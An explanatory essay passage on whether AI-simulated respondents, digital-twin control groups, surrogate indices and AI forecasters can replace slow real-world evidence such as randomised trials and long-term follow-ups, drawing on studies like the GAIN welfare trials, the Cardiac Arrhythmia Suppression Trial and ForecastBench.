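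Poor predictions can make the estimate worse. If the predictions vary as much as the answers but are unrelated to them, the errors have twice the variance of the answers, and the estimate from 100 people is only as precise as an ordinary average of 50. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the predictions according to how useful they are. Useless predictions get a weight near zero, which leaves the ordinary average of the measured people.

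In an experiment, the model's error may differ between the treated and untreated groups, so researchers need to measure people in both. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers software that helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and model predictions. Hullman and colleagues recommend this kind of statistical correction for studies meant to confirm a hypothesis. They consider uncorrected simulations useful for exploration, such as finding a confusing question or choosing which of many designs to try on people.

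Without measurements from real people, nobody can calculate the correction. Only the raw average of the predictions remains, and its bias does not shrink as more simulated people are added. The Columbia twins' averages differed from those of the real people by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues estimate makes the twins about as informative as a survey of 10 people.

### Computer-generated control groups

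Drug companies also use the term "digital twin", but usually for a model that predicts how a patient would do on a placebo. The model is trained on data from the control groups of earlier trials and from other patient records. The two ways of using it carry very different risks.

In the cautious version, the company still assigns patients at random to the drug or the placebo. The model uses measurements taken before treatment to predict how each patient would do on the placebo, and the analysis adjusts for that prediction. If a patient gets much worse, as predicted, the decline then adds less noise to the comparison. The bolder version drops some or all of the placebo patients and compares treated patients' outcomes with the predictions.

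Suppose the model predicts that patients will lose 6 points on a memory test over a year. General care has improved since the earlier trials, so patients on a placebo now lose only 4. The new drug has no effect, so patients who take it also lose 4. A randomised trial would show no difference between the two groups, and the company would learn that the drug doesn't work. If the company had no placebo group and compared treated patients with the model's prediction, the drug would seem to reduce the loss by 2 points.

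The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted the cautious version in its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022). The opinion covers randomised trials with continuous outcomes, such as test scores, and requires the model that predicts those outcomes to be built from data independent of the trial. A company may plan for fewer patients if it allows for uncertainty about how well the model will predict and if the trial remains large enough for its other purposes. The agency declined to endorse any general procedure for building the models, and warned that old control groups may be a poor guide once the available treatments have changed. Unlearn, which sells the method, says the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that the method does not deviate from current guidance.

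European regulators still see few such applications. Minutes of a May 2026 meeting between their statisticians and members of EFSPI, a federation of industry statisticians, record some scepticism about reducing the size of trials at all on these grounds (EFSPI, 2026). Trials also need enough patients to reveal side effects and differences between subgroups. The regulators also objected that a score combining many measurements is hard to interpret. The industry side answered that this should not matter if the score is used only to improve precision. That seems right for the estimate of the main effect, since random assignment protects it from bias even if the score is poor, but predicting placebo outcomes cannot reveal a drug's side effects.

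American law requires evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). The control group doesn't always have to be part of the same trial. *FDA Guidance about Considerations for the Design and Conduct* allows historical patients to serve as controls when doctors know a disease's natural course well and the disease does not improve without treatment.

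The FDA has been strict even when the outside control group consists of real patients. Fierce Biotech's *Small pools, big ideas* describes the agency's refusal to approve Biohaven's drug troriluzole for spinocerebellar ataxia, a disease that gradually destroys coordination. Biohaven had matched treated patients with similar untreated ones, but the FDA objected that the matching ignored other illnesses, supportive treatment and where patients lived. A randomised trial of the drug had already failed. The FDA also rejected uniQure's outside comparison for a gene therapy against Huntington's disease. An official argued that the outcome measure was too subjective, so patients who knew they had received the therapy might score better because of a placebo effect, which untreated patients could not have.

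A control group that exists only in a computer would face the same objections, along with doubts about the model. Pink Sheet's *US FDA ‘Thinking Deeply’ On ‘Digital Twins’ As Placebo Control* reports that the FDA's oncology centre has said it is open to considering digital twins as an alternative to placebo patients but is not ready to endorse them fully. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the June 2026 draft still requires one well-controlled trial, but appears to widen the circumstances in which a company can combine that trial with other evidence, such as patient registries, instead of running a second one.

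### Can a model predict the treated group as well?

Placebo groups are the easier half of a trial to predict, because earlier patients have already shown what happens without the drug. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) tested how well models predict the difference between the two groups. The main test used 878 comparisons from 655 drug trials and other medical trials with results posted since 2023. Claude Sonnet 5 read each trial's registered plan and predicted the difference. Its squared error was 57% lower than that from always predicting the average difference in earlier trials.

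Koyun then hid the name and description of the treatment. The error was still 46% lower, so most of the apparent skill came from information about the disease, the outcome and the type of comparison. Adding the treatment back removed only a fifth of the remaining error. That figure somewhat understates how much the model has learned about drugs, because the rest of the plan often reveals the treatment. A language model could name the hidden drug's class 45% of the time.

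Some of that fifth may also come from memorized published results. To rule this out, Koyun tested an older open-weight model, Llama 3.1, on 217 comparisons from trials that finished after its training data ended. Including the treatment in the model's input reduced its error by 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −10% to 12%. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether the model could predict the effect of an unfamiliar drug, and a stronger model might do better. But a company could not responsibly use such predictions in place of treated patients.

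### Policies without precedent

Synthetic data can replace some of the pilot work before a trial and some of the extra participants the trial would need for precision, especially in its control group, but not random assignment or the people who receive the treatment. Results from those people matter more the more a treatment differs from earlier ones, and a new kind of policy may differ from every earlier treatment.

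Researchers have already used simulated people to judge policies. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how adults with different skills evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, and mentions a simulation of universal basic income with more than 10,000 agents. These simulations may reveal objections that officials have overlooked. Predicting a policy's effects is harder, because the training data may contain many opinions about the policy but no record of anyone living under it. Officials also usually want to know how people will behave, which is where Li and Ji found the largest errors.

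Officials also can't assume that a correction from an older policy will work for a new one. Suppose a model's forecast of the share of parents who would use a childcare subsidy was 10 percentage points too high. Subtracting 10 points from its forecast for free preschool is right only if the model makes the same error there, and checking that requires data from parents who have been offered free preschool.

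California could simulate which families will enrol their children in transitional kindergarten next year, compare the predictions with the decisions of a few hundred real families, and correct the forecast for the rest. It could just as easily simulate a million 40-year-olds who had attended transitional kindergarten in 2025, and their salaries. But there will be no real 40-year-olds from that group to correct those salaries against until 2061.

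## Can early results stand in for outcomes decades away?

Researchers can measure children's reading at eight and whether they finish high school by about 18, long before they can observe the same people's earnings at 40. An early outcome is called a surrogate when researchers use it in place of a later one they have not yet observed. Cancer trials, for example, often measure tumour size instead of waiting to count deaths.

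A single early outcome rarely captures all of a treatment's effects, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines many early outcomes into one prediction of the late outcome.

### Building the index

The method needs two datasets. One comes from a trial and records who received the treatment and everyone's early outcomes, but not their late outcomes. The other covers different people and records their early and late outcomes, but not whether they received the treatment.

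Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, use the example of a programme that gives cash to the parents of 8-year-olds. The researchers want to know whether more of the children will finish high school at 18, but have followed them only to age 10. They proceed in three steps:

1. Learn. In the second dataset, they fit a model that predicts whether a child will finish high school from test scores, school enrolment and height at age 10.
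2. Predict. They apply the model to every child in the trial. The prediction is the child's surrogate index.
3. Compare. They subtract the average index of the untreated children from that of the treated children. The difference is the estimated effect on graduation.

Suppose each extra point in reading in the second dataset goes with a chance of graduating that is 1 percentage point higher, and each extra point in mathematics with a chance that is 2 percentage points higher. If the cash raises reading by 3 points and mathematics by 1, the estimated effect on graduation is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 percentage points. AI can most obviously contribute in the first step, because the model there can be either a simple regression like this one or a large neural network.

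### Three assumptions

Let W be the treatment (1 for people who receive it and 0 for the rest), S the early outcomes, Y the late outcome and X the characteristics that researchers recorded before the treatment. P says which dataset a person belongs to, E for the experiment or O for the other, observational dataset. Y(1) and Y(0) are the late outcomes that a person would have with and without the treatment, and S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding early outcomes. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the conditions after the vertical bar say which people we are comparing. Athey and colleagues assume:

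- Unconfoundedness: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E. Among trial participants with the same characteristics, who receives the treatment has nothing to do with how they would fare with or without it.
- Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E. Once we know a participant's characteristics and early outcomes, learning whether that person received the treatment tells us nothing more about the late outcome.
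- Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X. People with the same characteristics and early outcomes have the same distribution of late outcomes in both datasets.

Random assignment guarantees the first assumption. The comparability assumption can fail if the second dataset is old and the link between school results and outcomes later in life has since changed.

Surrogacy can fail in two ways. The treatment may affect the late outcome by a route that the early outcomes miss, as when smaller classes improve social skills that no test measures. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes this as common in practice. Or a hidden factor may influence both the early and the late outcomes, so that changing the early one would change the late one less than the data suggest. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for this problem.

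Using several surrogates makes a bypass less likely. Athey and colleagues give the example of a shop that judges its advertisements by their clicks. In past data, people who clicked often went on to buy. A misleading advertisement attracts many clicks from people who don't want the product, so clicks alone would make it look successful. Also measuring the time people spend on the shop's website would reveal much of the difference.

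### An effect the data cannot show

A small example shows what remains unknown. Suppose the late outcome follows the rule

Y = 2S + dW

where d is the part of the treatment's effect that bypasses the surrogate. If the treatment raises S by 0.5, its true effect on Y is 2 × 0.5 + d = 1 + d.

Suppose that nobody in the dataset containing Y received the treatment. W is 0 for all of them, so Y = 2S in their records. In the trial, the treatment raises S by 0.5. The surrogate index therefore estimates the effect on Y as 2 × 0.5 = 1, whatever d is.

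| d | Link between S and Y in the second dataset | Effect on S in the trial | Surrogate index estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y = 2S | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | Y = 2S | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | Y = 2S | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| −3 | Y = 2S | 0.5 | 1 | −2 |

The available data are the same in every row, so the likelihood ratio between any two values of d is 1. A better AI model would not help, because the model of the link between S and Y is already perfect.

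Athey and colleagues note that, in general, surrogacy would be testable if someone had recorded the treatment, the early outcomes and the late outcome for the same people. With the two separate datasets, it "has no testable implications", and they prove that the same is true of the three assumptions together. They add that when surrogacy fails, the calculation still measures the treatment's effect on the index. That effect is a sensible summary of the early results, but a legislator who wants to know about earnings also needs d.

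The error is small if d is small. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) reports that a related method's estimates were robust to moderate violations of surrogacy in both simulated and real experiments. But the two datasets can't show whether a violation is moderate.

### Drugs that suppressed the warning sign

In the 1980s, cardiologists encountered what amounted to a large, harmful d. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are at greater risk of sudden death, and several drugs suppress those beats, so the number of extra beats looked like a good surrogate for the risk of dying.

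The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), patients first tried a drug, and only those whose extra heartbeats it suppressed entered the comparison. The investigators then randomly assigned them to continue treatment or take a placebo. The treatment had already worked in all of these patients, judged by the surrogate. Over an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

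The later report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), counted 43 deaths from arrhythmia among patients on the two drugs and 16 among those on a placebo, so the drugs had increased the deaths they were supposed to prevent. The results also make it doubtful that more surrogates would have exposed the danger, because fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and other nonfatal problems were about equally common in both groups. An index that included all of them would probably still have favoured the drugs. Even after the trial, the investigators did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths, so nobody could have known in advance what else to measure.

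The trial exposed the mistake within a year because the deaths came quickly. If a surrogate for earnings at 40 were as misleading, a state could expand a harmful programme for decades before anyone found out.

### Nine years of employment from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a case where they already knew the answer. In the late 1980s, California ran randomised trials of GAIN, a programme that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people took part and 1,040 served as controls. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the share of people employed in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points.

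The researchers hid the later outcomes in Riverside. They learned the link between early and late outcomes from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had received the treatment there. They then estimated the nine-year effect in Riverside from different numbers of early quarters, using employment, earnings and welfare payments as surrogates:

| Quarters of early outcomes | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index estimate of the nine-year effect |
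|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 (all nine years) | 6.4 | 5.8 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true effect. Assuming that the early gain would last would have overstated the effect by more than 80%, because much of the gain faded. The index did better because it used data from the other counties on how weakly early employment predicts employment years later. Athey and colleagues also report that the index cut the standard error, a measure of an estimate's typical random error, by 35%. The index can give a more precise estimate than the actual nine-year outcome because it leaves out later fluctuations unrelated to the early outcomes.

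The test was easier than predicting the effects of preschool in several ways. The first six quarters were part of the nine-year average, and about 30% of the total gain had occurred by then. The other three counties had run versions of the same programme, so their data included people who had received similar help. Someone working in 1990 would not have known that six quarters were enough, and using only three would have given an estimate a third too low.

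Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could also check the assumptions directly. With six quarters of surrogates, surrogacy held up well for employment, but comparability did not, because people in Riverside had slightly different employment from people elsewhere with the same early records. The estimate was still close to the true effect. If surrogacy is not assumed, the same six quarters are consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 percentage points to a gain of 12.4.

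### Nine trials with known endings

One success in California doesn't show how the method performs elsewhere. Bernard and colleagues tested it on nine randomised trials from poorer countries that measured outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment. The programmes included cash grants in Uganda and Sri Lanka, psychotherapy for mothers in Pakistan and deworming pills for Kenyan schoolchildren. For each trial, the researchers hid the late outcomes, estimated the effects from earlier surveys and compared these estimates with the effects measured later. They usually trained the prediction model on the trial's own control group, which made the training data as comparable as possible to the data used for the estimates.

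The index underestimated positive effects by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. The average true effect was only 0.105 standard deviations, so the index captured little more than half of it. Its standard errors were about half as large as those from the real long-term outcomes, which can mislead readers by putting a narrow margin of error around an estimate that tends to be too low.

Bernard and colleagues suggest two reasons for the underestimate. The surveys probably missed some of the ways the programmes helped. Deworming, for example, might raise adult income through both better schooling and better social skills, but the surveys recorded only the first. Prediction models also tend to produce estimates that are too close to the average, which makes the treated and untreated groups look more alike than they are.

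They recommend treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on a programme's benefits. This works if the effects the surveys miss mostly point in the same direction as those they record. That may often be true of cash grants and deworming, but with the heart drugs the missing effect was harmful and larger than any benefit from suppressing extra beats. The trials may also make the method look better than it is, because researchers usually pay for long follow-ups when early results are strong, and strong early results make late outcomes easier to predict.

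### Would better prediction help?

Bernard and colleagues found that the size of the error in the estimated treatment effect did not depend on how well the model in the first step predicted late outcomes. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92. XGBoost, a machine-learning method that often wins prediction contests, had an average error of −0.057 standard deviations, compared with −0.049 for ordinary linear regression.

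A model can predict well by using information that the treatment doesn't affect. Suppose a model predicts higher adult earnings for children with richer grandparents. This makes its predictions more accurate, but preschool doesn't change their grandparents' wealth, and random assignment makes that wealth about equal in the two groups, so it adds nothing to the estimated effect of preschool. To estimate that effect, the model needs to capture the things that preschool changes and that later affect earnings.

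XGBoost is far simpler than the AI systems of late 2026, and a system that has read the research literature might choose better surrogates. But in the example with d, no system could do better from the two datasets alone. If stronger AI reduces the error, it will probably be by improving what researchers measure. For instance, it could score recordings of children working together, so that a social skill that used to be part of d could serve as a surrogate. Bernard and colleagues also advise anyone planning to use the method to collect more data on the steps between a treatment and its late effects.

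A newer analysis of the California data also suggests that accuracy depends partly on how much is measured. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) tested several machine-learning methods with 2 to 12 quarters of employment records, and every method's error fell as the number of quarters rose. The paper's own method was more robust than the others at every record length, so the choice of model also made some difference.

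### Replacing one estimate with a range

If researchers cannot check surrogacy, they can still show how much their answer depends on it. Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, replace the assumption with an adjustable number, Kendall's tau, which measures how strongly the treatment and the late outcome are still associated among people with the same characteristics and early outcomes. Tau is 0 if surrogacy holds, positive if the treatment has extra benefits that the surrogates miss, and negative if it does harm that they miss. Each value gives a different estimate of the long-term effect, and a range of values gives bounds on that effect.

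The widest bounds come from the two most extreme cases. Suppose ten households have the same early outcomes, five of them received the treatment, and their later assets are worth $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000. The data don't show which households own which amounts. If the treated households are the five richest, they own $800 on average and the others $300, so the treatment raises later assets by $500 beyond its effect through the early outcomes. If they are the five poorest, it lowers them by $500. Under surrogacy, the two groups own the same amount on average.

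Fan and colleagues applied this to a programme in Pakistan that gave productive assets to randomly chosen poor households. They used five measures of welfare after two years to estimate the effect on the value of household assets after three. The widest bounds ran from a loss of $131.80 to a gain of $148.80, although these surrogates preceded the outcome by only a year. The estimated benefit became statistically distinguishable from zero once tau rose above about 0.032, a very small departure from surrogacy.

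Knowledge about the treatment can narrow the bounds. Fan and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that smaller classes don't reduce later earnings among children with the same test scores. This rules out negative values of tau and makes the surrogate index a lower bound, which is how Bernard and colleagues suggest reading it. But the assumption has to come from outside the data, and the same assumption about encainide would have been wrong.

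Athey and colleagues had stated that, without surrogacy, the data are consistent with an effect of any size when the outcome can take any value. Fan and colleagues corrected this, noting that comparability fixes the distribution of late outcomes and so limits how much the two groups can differ. Their bounds therefore depend on comparability, and they are working on a separate analysis of what happens when it fails.

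In the earlier example, everyone in the dataset containing Y was untreated and had Y = 2S exactly, so there is no spread of outcomes to divide between the groups. The bounds shrink to a single value of 1, although the true effect is 1 + d. If d isn't 0, treated people in the trial have different late outcomes from people with the same S in the other dataset, which violates comparability. A narrow range can therefore be falsely reassuring if the treatment is new and nobody in the older data received it.

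### A library of tested surrogates

Athey and colleagues think the best next step is to build a public library of surrogate indices. For each kind of programme, researchers would record the smallest set of early outcomes that had correctly predicted the late effects in completed studies. If six quarters of employment and earnings data were enough for many job-training programmes, researchers could use the same index for a new one with some confidence. The California test would be one of the first entries.

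A completed long trial provides the evidence that the two separate datasets lack. It records the treatment, the early outcomes and the late outcome for the same people, so researchers can measure d for that treatment. Applying the result to a new programme still requires assuming that its d is similar, but that assumption becomes more plausible as a wider variety of programmes pass the test.

A useful library would need many trials. Suppose a surrogate has correctly predicted the direction of the effect in all nine of nine trials, and we can treat those trials as random draws from the kind of programme we care about. A surrogate that fails 28% of the time would have about a 1-in-20 chance of that perfect record. For a surrogate that fails 5% of the time, a perfect record would be that unlikely only after 59 trials.

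Internet companies can collect that many quickly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, most of them lasting between three days and three months. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts also found that it was often hard to improve on a simple surrogate, such as the early value of the outcome they cared about.

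However, an early effect can later reverse. When Facebook began sending people only the notifications that seemed relevant, time spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. Few platforms have run a large and representative enough set of long experiments to learn surrogates from them. The experts concluded that "there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

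Each preschool entry in the library takes decades to complete, and AI can't shorten that wait, just as it can't shorten the follow-up in a drug trial. It could help to add old trials to the library by finding them, matching their tests to modern ones and tracing the participants. Cheaper tracing would also make it easier to follow up trials with disappointing early results, which researchers now tend to abandon. Without those trials, the library would mostly show how surrogates perform when a programme starts well.

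Until there are enough entries, researchers have to rely on stated assumptions. In *Identification of Long-Term Treatment Effects via Temporal Links, Observational, and Experimental Data*, Obradović (2025) proves that a short trial adds nothing to what older data show about long-term effects unless we assume something about how early and late outcomes are linked. He then combines a short trial of Head Start, the federal preschool programme, with a survey that followed other children into adulthood. He assumes, among other things, that children with better early test scores do at least as well later, on average. He estimates that Head Start raises the probability of finishing high school by 2.4% and lowers the probability of being neither in work nor in education by 2.8% to 4.2%. Earlier studies that compared siblings found larger effects.

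Obradović's survey included adults who had attended Head Start. No survey can yet include adults who attended transitional kindergarten, so California can't rule out a positive or a negative d. But the first children from the smaller 2012 programme have now reached high-school graduation age, and their graduation records could soon serve as a later surrogate than third-grade test scores. Those children will turn 40 around 2047, about 14 years before the children who were four in 2025.

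## Does skill at short-range forecasting carry over to long-range questions?

A forecaster can put a probability on almost any future outcome, including whether California's programme will raise earnings in 2061. Like the engineer's report to the stadium manager, that probability is at most higher-order evidence, and its value depends on how often the forecaster is right. AI systems now have excellent records on questions that resolve within months. But anyone who trusts a forecast for 2061 because of such a record is using short-range accuracy as a surrogate for long-range accuracy, which may fail as other surrogates have.

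### How to score a forecast

Most forecasting contests use some version of the Brier score. If f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (f − x)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence makes scores worse on average. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 from forecasting 70% and 0.30 from forecasting 100%.

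A good score requires calibration, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. It also requires telling likely events from unlikely ones. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. If only 2% of the listed events happen, answering 0% to every question scores 0.02, which looks very good but takes no skill. Comparing two forecasters fairly therefore requires giving them the same questions or adjusting their scores for difficulty.

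### Parity over a few months

ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system did best, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap that large between equally good forecasters. This is compatible with equal skill but does not prove it, and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

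AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. They took first, second and fifth place in the season that ended on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. But the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, likens recent tournament results to exhibition matches.

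Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench's human forecasts all date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Teams that discuss and revise their forecasts usually do better. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

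Another series of contests avoids the problem of an old baseline. Each season, Metaculus pays ten professionals for fresh forecasts, hides them from the bots, and compares the two teams on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the best ten bots by about 20 points per question. In spring 2026 they led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest lead as 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. So at a range of a few months, the best AI systems and the best people are now about equally accurate.

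### A head start from the market

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price or the crowd's forecast from ten days before their own forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines how much this information helps, using results up to August. The scores are on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, as Good Judgment explains in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

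| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024, with the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. After Dominus corrected for having run 527 tests, no entry reliably beat that price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

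The basic models lack the leading systems' search tools, so 51.5 probably understates how well the best AI could forecast without seeing market prices. But nobody trades on Californian earnings in 2061, so a forecaster of those earnings would have no market price to use.

A second advantage of AI, fast research, also shrinks as the horizon lengthens. *Tetlock Among the Machines* credits AI mainly with doing a week of human research in half an hour. For one Cup question, an AI agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Such documents are valuable because the outcome is close and partly decided. No comparable documents exist for a question about 2061, so the forecaster has to rely on base rates and causal theories. AI may be good at that too, but a four-month contest hardly tests it.

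Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters were more confident than the AI system or the market that a cut was coming in September 2025, and they were right. Their greater confidence is weak evidence of better judgment, since raising a correct forecast from 90% to 100% improves the Brier score for that question by only 0.01.

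### Eighty questions and twenty-five years

Testing AI systems directly on long-range questions would require many of those questions to resolve. Suppose one forecaster picks the right side of yes-or-no questions 80% of the time and another does so 90% of the time. On ten questions, the weaker one has a 38% chance of getting at least nine right and the stronger one has a 74% chance, so a score of nine or ten barely separates them. On 80 questions, the weaker one has about a 6% chance of getting at least 70 right and the stronger one has an 83% chance, so it takes roughly 80 resolved questions to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

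A forecasting platform can collect 80 answers in a single season if its questions resolve in weeks. If it asks 80 questions about the world 25 years from now, it has to wait 25 years for the answers, and they won't be independent. A major war or long depression would change trade, birth rates, borders and wages together, so a forecaster who failed to foresee it would get many of the questions wrong.

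We can estimate how much this matters. Let n be the number of questions and ρ the correlation between being right on one question and being right on another. Then the questions are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 80 questions are worth about 9. A million questions are worth just under 10, because as n grows the result approaches 1/ρ. An AI can answer a million questions in an afternoon, but they would all share the same 25 years of history. At this correlation, the equivalent of 80 independent questions would take more than eight separate periods of 25 years, or over two centuries.

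Developers also replace AI forecasters every few months, so a 25-year record completed in 2051 would describe a system long out of use. That record would still be informative if later systems reasoned in similar ways, but this would be another assumption to defend.

These limits would apply to any forecaster. Better AI might still make long-range forecasts much more accurate, but answering more questions about the same period wouldn't prove their accuracy any sooner.

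### Forecasts that have already come due

Some long-range forecasts made decades ago can now be scored. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed them for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and found surprisingly few lessons. Many forecasts were too vague. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be. Others gave no probabilities, or had no simple forecasting method to compare them with, so nobody can tell whether the correct ones were hard to get right.

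Even precise forecasts were hard to score. A follow-up study commissioned by Open Philanthropy treated each forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A forecast made in 1975 correctly listed the antennas that would make up a network of space communication stations in 1985, but the study scored it as 13 years off because the antennas had already been there in 1972.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research avoids most of these problems, but little of it covers forecasts more than five years ahead. In his later tournaments, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance about a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were roughly as accurate 375 days ahead as 125. Muehlhauser considers this compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but admits that the data don't extend far enough to show this.

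The best direct evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, in which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups judged how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also judged how likely certain borders were to change. Some forecasters had studied the topic professionally, and others were well-educated generalists.

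The table gives average Brier scores, along with the score for always forecasting the frequency at which such events turned out to happen. This baseline is demanding because nobody knew those frequencies in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Specialists | Generalists | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
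| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Some people could forecast some developments 25 years ahead. On average, the nuclear specialists gave a 72% chance of becoming declared nuclear powers within that time to the countries that did, and 9% to those that didn't. They spent about a minute on each country. Specialists in border disputes, however, did no better than generalists.

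Errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons, and Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy declines more slowly for forecasters who have an early advantage. This is some reason to trust forecasters with a good short-range record on the same topic, but the pattern comes from only two topics.

The study has other weaknesses, most of which Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. They chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance. Forecasters could not choose a probability between 0% and 10%, and 65% of all answers were 0%. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status during the period, so the specialists' success over 25 years depends on a handful of events, however many forecasts the researchers scored.

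One event could have reversed another of their findings. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave nuclear war within ten years an average probability of 5%, compared with 13% from the others, and scored better because there was no war. If one had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that experts who consider a risk less likely than the public does will lose their lead whenever it occurs.

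Hindustan Times quotes a forecaster at the AI company Mantic who thinks human judgment is still better than AI at forecasting years ahead. He may be right, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this properly.

There may also be a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast. Weather forecasts become useless after about 15 days because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow into large ones. Some scholars think politics behaves similarly. Even in chaotic systems, though, some questions about the distant future can be answered. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. The nuclear specialists likewise couldn't know the date of a test, but they could identify countries with the means and motive to carry one out.

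### Replaying the past

A quicker approach is to ask an AI about a period that is already over. Developers give it only the information available on some past date, let it forecast what came next, and score the answers immediately. Hindustan Times describes start-ups using these replays for practice, running the same questions repeatedly with different instructions, which human forecasters can't do because they would remember the outcome.

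The difficulty is keeping the outcome away from the AI, and it can leak in through several routes:

- The model may have read about the outcome during training.
- A web page dated before the cutoff may contain a later update, or the search engine may have the date wrong.
- Someone who knows what happened may have chosen the questions. Asking in 2026 whether an obscure bank would fail in 2023 already gives something away.
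- Developers may try a hundred versions of a system on the same past questions and keep the best, whose lead is then partly luck.

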